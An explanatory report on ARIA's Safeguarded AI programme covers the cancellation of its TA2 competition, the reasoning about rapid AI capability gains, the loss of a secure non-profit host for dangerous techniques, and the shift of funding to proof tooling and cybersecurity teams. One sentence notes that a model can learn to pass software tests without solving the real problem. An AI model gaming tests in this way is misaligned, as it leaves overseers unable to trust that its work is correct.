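ARIA's ban on for-profit hosts did not exclude any of the three from Phase 1, because it applied to the organisation that would carry out the research, not to whoever planned it. To carry out the research, Conjecture would have had to found an affiliated non-profit with a separate board. The word "Limited" in Recursive Safeguarding's name does not show whether it is for-profit, since companies with shareholders use it and so do many companies limited by guarantee, a common form for British non-profits. The Manufacturing Technology Centre would have had trouble with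 the rule that the board have a single mission, because its board already has other work to do.

ARIA has not published the number of applications, the size of any team's grant or the text of any proposal, and it has not said whether anyone used the late route into Phase 1. Not knowing how many strong applicants there were makes it harder to tell whether ARIA changed its mind about the research or failed to find founders.

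### The decision to stop

Dalrymple gave the only detailed account of the cancellation in an interview that ARIA published on 28 November 2025. He said it had not occurred to him that the agency could abandon the selection "so close to applications closing". The call opened on 25 June and was due to close on 1 October, so ARIA must have decided between those dates, most likely in September. It has not said when it told the applicants.

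The mathematician John Baez publicly mentioned a wider change in the programme before the interview. Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), posted on his blog on 20 November, described a meeting of 60 people in Edinburgh and mentioned that Dalrymple had "changed the plan recently". Baez was writing about the theory teams, so the post does not help to date the end of TA2.

By Dalrymple's account, the decision took two conversations. In the first, he told Nora Ammann, then the programme's Technical Specialist, and Ant Rowstron, ARIA's Chief Technology Officer, that the selection would more likely than not end without a winner. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" and Dalrymple quickly agreed. Ilan Gur, then chief executive, approved the idea on a call. According to ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026), Rowstron had joined only in June, the month the Phase 2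 call opened. It may have been easier for a newcomer to suggest dropping a competition the others had been preparing for a year.

Dalrymple's reason was that the work had lost much of its value. He now expected many of the capabilities TA2 was meant to develop to arrive soon "by default", as AI companies improved their general-purpose models. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had found the same in its tests of the last four or five models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task can take them before a model fails at it half the time.

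Four or five models in a row are much better evidence than one surprising release, but that evidence was about software. Of TA2's four objectives, safety verification is the most like programming, because a proof certificate is written in a formal language and a machine can check it. World-modelling is less like programming, because much of what engineers know about a grid is in their heads, and no automatic test will reveal that a model has left out a way for the grid to fail.

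The schedule strengthened Dalrymple's case. The TA2 organisation would have spent its first nine months without a finished modelling language. To justify the grant, any advantage it then gained over commercial models would have had to last through the end of 2027, and those models had been exceeding Dalrymple's expectations for a year.

The teams may also have been disappointing. ARIA had promised the funded teams meetings, so Dalrymple probably had a fair idea by September of what they would propose. In the interview he attributed his doubts entirely to the falling value of the research and passed no judgement on the applicants, though he might have said the same out of tact if they had disappointed him.

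ARIA was under no pressure to make the award just to spend the money. ARIA reports that it spent £152.3 million of an authorised £184 million in 2025–26 and that it does not try to use up its limit. In the same report, its chair, Matt Clifford, writes that Programme Directors need the freedom to stop projects and redirect funding. Stopping TA2 cost the agency at most the £1 million it had set aside for Phase 1.

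The applicants lost more in proportion. Teams without Phase 1 money had worked without pay on proposals of up to 50 pages, and some may already have asked donors for pledges towards the £3.6 million of outside funding. Stopping before the deadline spared them the final weeks of work, but it also meant that ARIA never compared the finished proposals. One of these might have made a case for the organisation that did not depend on its being ahead in machine learning.

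### Capabilities without a host

There was such a case, because ARIA had wanted TA2 to provide both machine-learning research and a secure non-profit whose board would control the results. Progress at AI companies can supply the research but not the non-profit. Most frontier AI companies are also for-profit, and ARIA had ruled out for-profit hosts.

This hardly matters for obtaining a safe grid controller, because the checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who found it, and TA2 would have adapted models from these same companies anyway. However, the host was also meant to contain dangerous techniques, and that protection is lost. By dropping the research, ARIA avoids adding to the danger of misuse itself, but AI companies can develop similar techniques, and their own boards will decide what to release.

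ARIA later gave a better argument against the host, though it was discussing other parts of the programme. When it redirected TA3, ARIA said the pace of AI had disproved an earlier hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk, dual-use AI openly available. A sealed facility makes most sense if the most dangerous models stay locked up and only vetted products come out. If anyone can use comparable models, locking up one British non-profit's copies protects much less. In its May 2026 thesis, ARIA added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, which weakened the case for building an institution that other countries might copy.

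These arguments do not resolve the problem, because publishing a method that makes capable models carry out a malicious specification more reliably can still do harm even when the models are openly available. Dalrymple did not use either argument in November to explain the end of TA2.

Someone else must now also take over the host's routine duties, such as maintaining TA1's code. In the May thesis, ARIA says it is "still trying to figure out" the code's maintenance and governance after the programme ends. ARIA still funds research on governance models for organisations that do advanced AI research, as one of its sociotechnical projects, led by Alex Petropoulos at the Centre for Future Generations. But the programme no longer includes plans to found an organisation that could try out these models.

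On capabilities alone, Dalrymple's forecast has held up well. In 2026 AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of famous open problems in mathematics, so finding proofs, which he called uncertain in 2024, no longer looks like the main obstacle. ARIA also cites a test in which Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job the testers estimated would take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

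A mathematical problem has an exact statement, though, and the toolkit had an original to compare against. A power grid has neither, so these successes are weaker evidence about world-modelling. HASH is a start-up with several roles in the programme. Its chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons (2026), wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, a post on the company's website, that HASH still thinks the world-modelling question matters and will keep investing in it. HASH sells modelling software, so it has an obvious interest in this view, but it also has experience of the problem. Its TA3 team interviewed more than 80 people in the biopharmaceutical supply chain to learn how it works before modelling it.

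### What replaced TA2

In the May 2026 thesis, ARIA says it moved the £18 million to TA1, now called "Tooling". The original toolkit was for proving the safety of systems that control physical equipment. ARIA now also wants it to cover software, computer chips, groups of AI agents and scientific models.

The new design follows from the decision not to train specialised AI. The programme has to work with whatever AI models the companies release, so it can adapt only the tools. Existing proof software was made for people, who work slowly and store their work in text files. ARIA plans a database in which large numbers of AI agents can each work on their own copy of a model and merge the results later. To add a theorem, an agent has to supply a proof, which the database checks before accepting the entry. Every stored theorem is therefore true, provided the checker and its axioms are sound.

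Part of the old TA2 agenda survives in this work. For a system controlled by a neural network, a direct proof of safety is often out of reach, so ARIA wants the toolkit to handle "neural certificates", which AI can find by training. The classic example of a certificate is a Lyapunov function. Suppose that a grid has to return to its normal state, x₀, after a disturbance. A Lyapunov function V gives every state x of the grid a number, such that:

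V(x₀) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, and V falls as the grid moves from any other state

V behaves rather like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If such a function exists and mild technical conditions hold, the grid will settle back to x₀. Finding V by hand may be infeasible for a complicated system, but researchers can train a neural network to represent it and use a small, trusted program to verify that it meets the required conditions. TA2(c), the objective on safety verification, was meant to achieve something close to this.

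ARIA also dropped the secrecy it had planned for TA2. Dalrymple now expects AI companies to use the open-source toolkit to train their next models, because a valid proof has to cover every case, while a model can learn to pass a set of software tests without solving the problem behind them. Better models would then make the toolkit more useful. The earlier concern about misuse also applies to those models.

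ARIA then cancelled the second phase of TA3, let the existing teams finish their projects, and made cybersecurity the main focus for applications. Dalrymple became a Technical Advisor and Ammann took over as Programme Director.

Dalrymple favoured moving towards software because a team can test it much faster than a power station. He reasoned that if AI is going to change society sooner than he had thought, the programme has to have an effect sooner too. His leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once ran over dedicated wires now use the internet.

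HACMS, a programme at the American defence research agency DARPA, had already shown that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. Kathleen Fisher, who created HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. Proving software correct has always been difficult because the labour required grows quickly with the size of the system. ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of that work.

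ARIA is pursuing this bet through the 2026 TA2, whose call opened on 18 May. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026), a notice of the competition, ARIA planned to pay three to six "blue teams" between £2.5 million and £3.5 million each to build secure software with machine-checked proofs. An independent "red team", with £2 million to £3 million, would try to break into every system. At those rates, the plan would cost between £9.5 million and £24 million. ARIA has since begun taking blue-team proposals on a rolling basis and has promised to announce the first-round teams later.

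Unlike the old TA2, this arrangement does not depend on a single recipient. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, so ARIA will have attack results within months of the start.

ARIA says the old £18 million went to tooling, so that money does not appear to be funding the cybersecurity work. But the published figures leave limited room for a new call. Before the change, ARIA had budgeted £24.1 million for the first year of TA1's theory work, TA1's software and the first phases of TA2 and TA3. The £18 million for tooling brings the total to £42.1 million. ARIA still puts the whole programme at £59 million, which leaves £16.9 million, and the sociotechnical grants have to come out of that too. The cheapest version of the cybersecurity plan would fit, but the full £24 million would not, unless some of the earlier budgets went unspent or ARIA found more money. The May thesis gives no breakdown.

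ARIA still lists grid balancing as a possible application once the tools are ready. For now, the cybersecurity teams will test whether AI can help prove that large pieces of software are secure. TA2 was meant to demonstrate that an AI controller with a proven limit on the harm it can do could outperform one without such a limit, and the teams' work will not test that claim.
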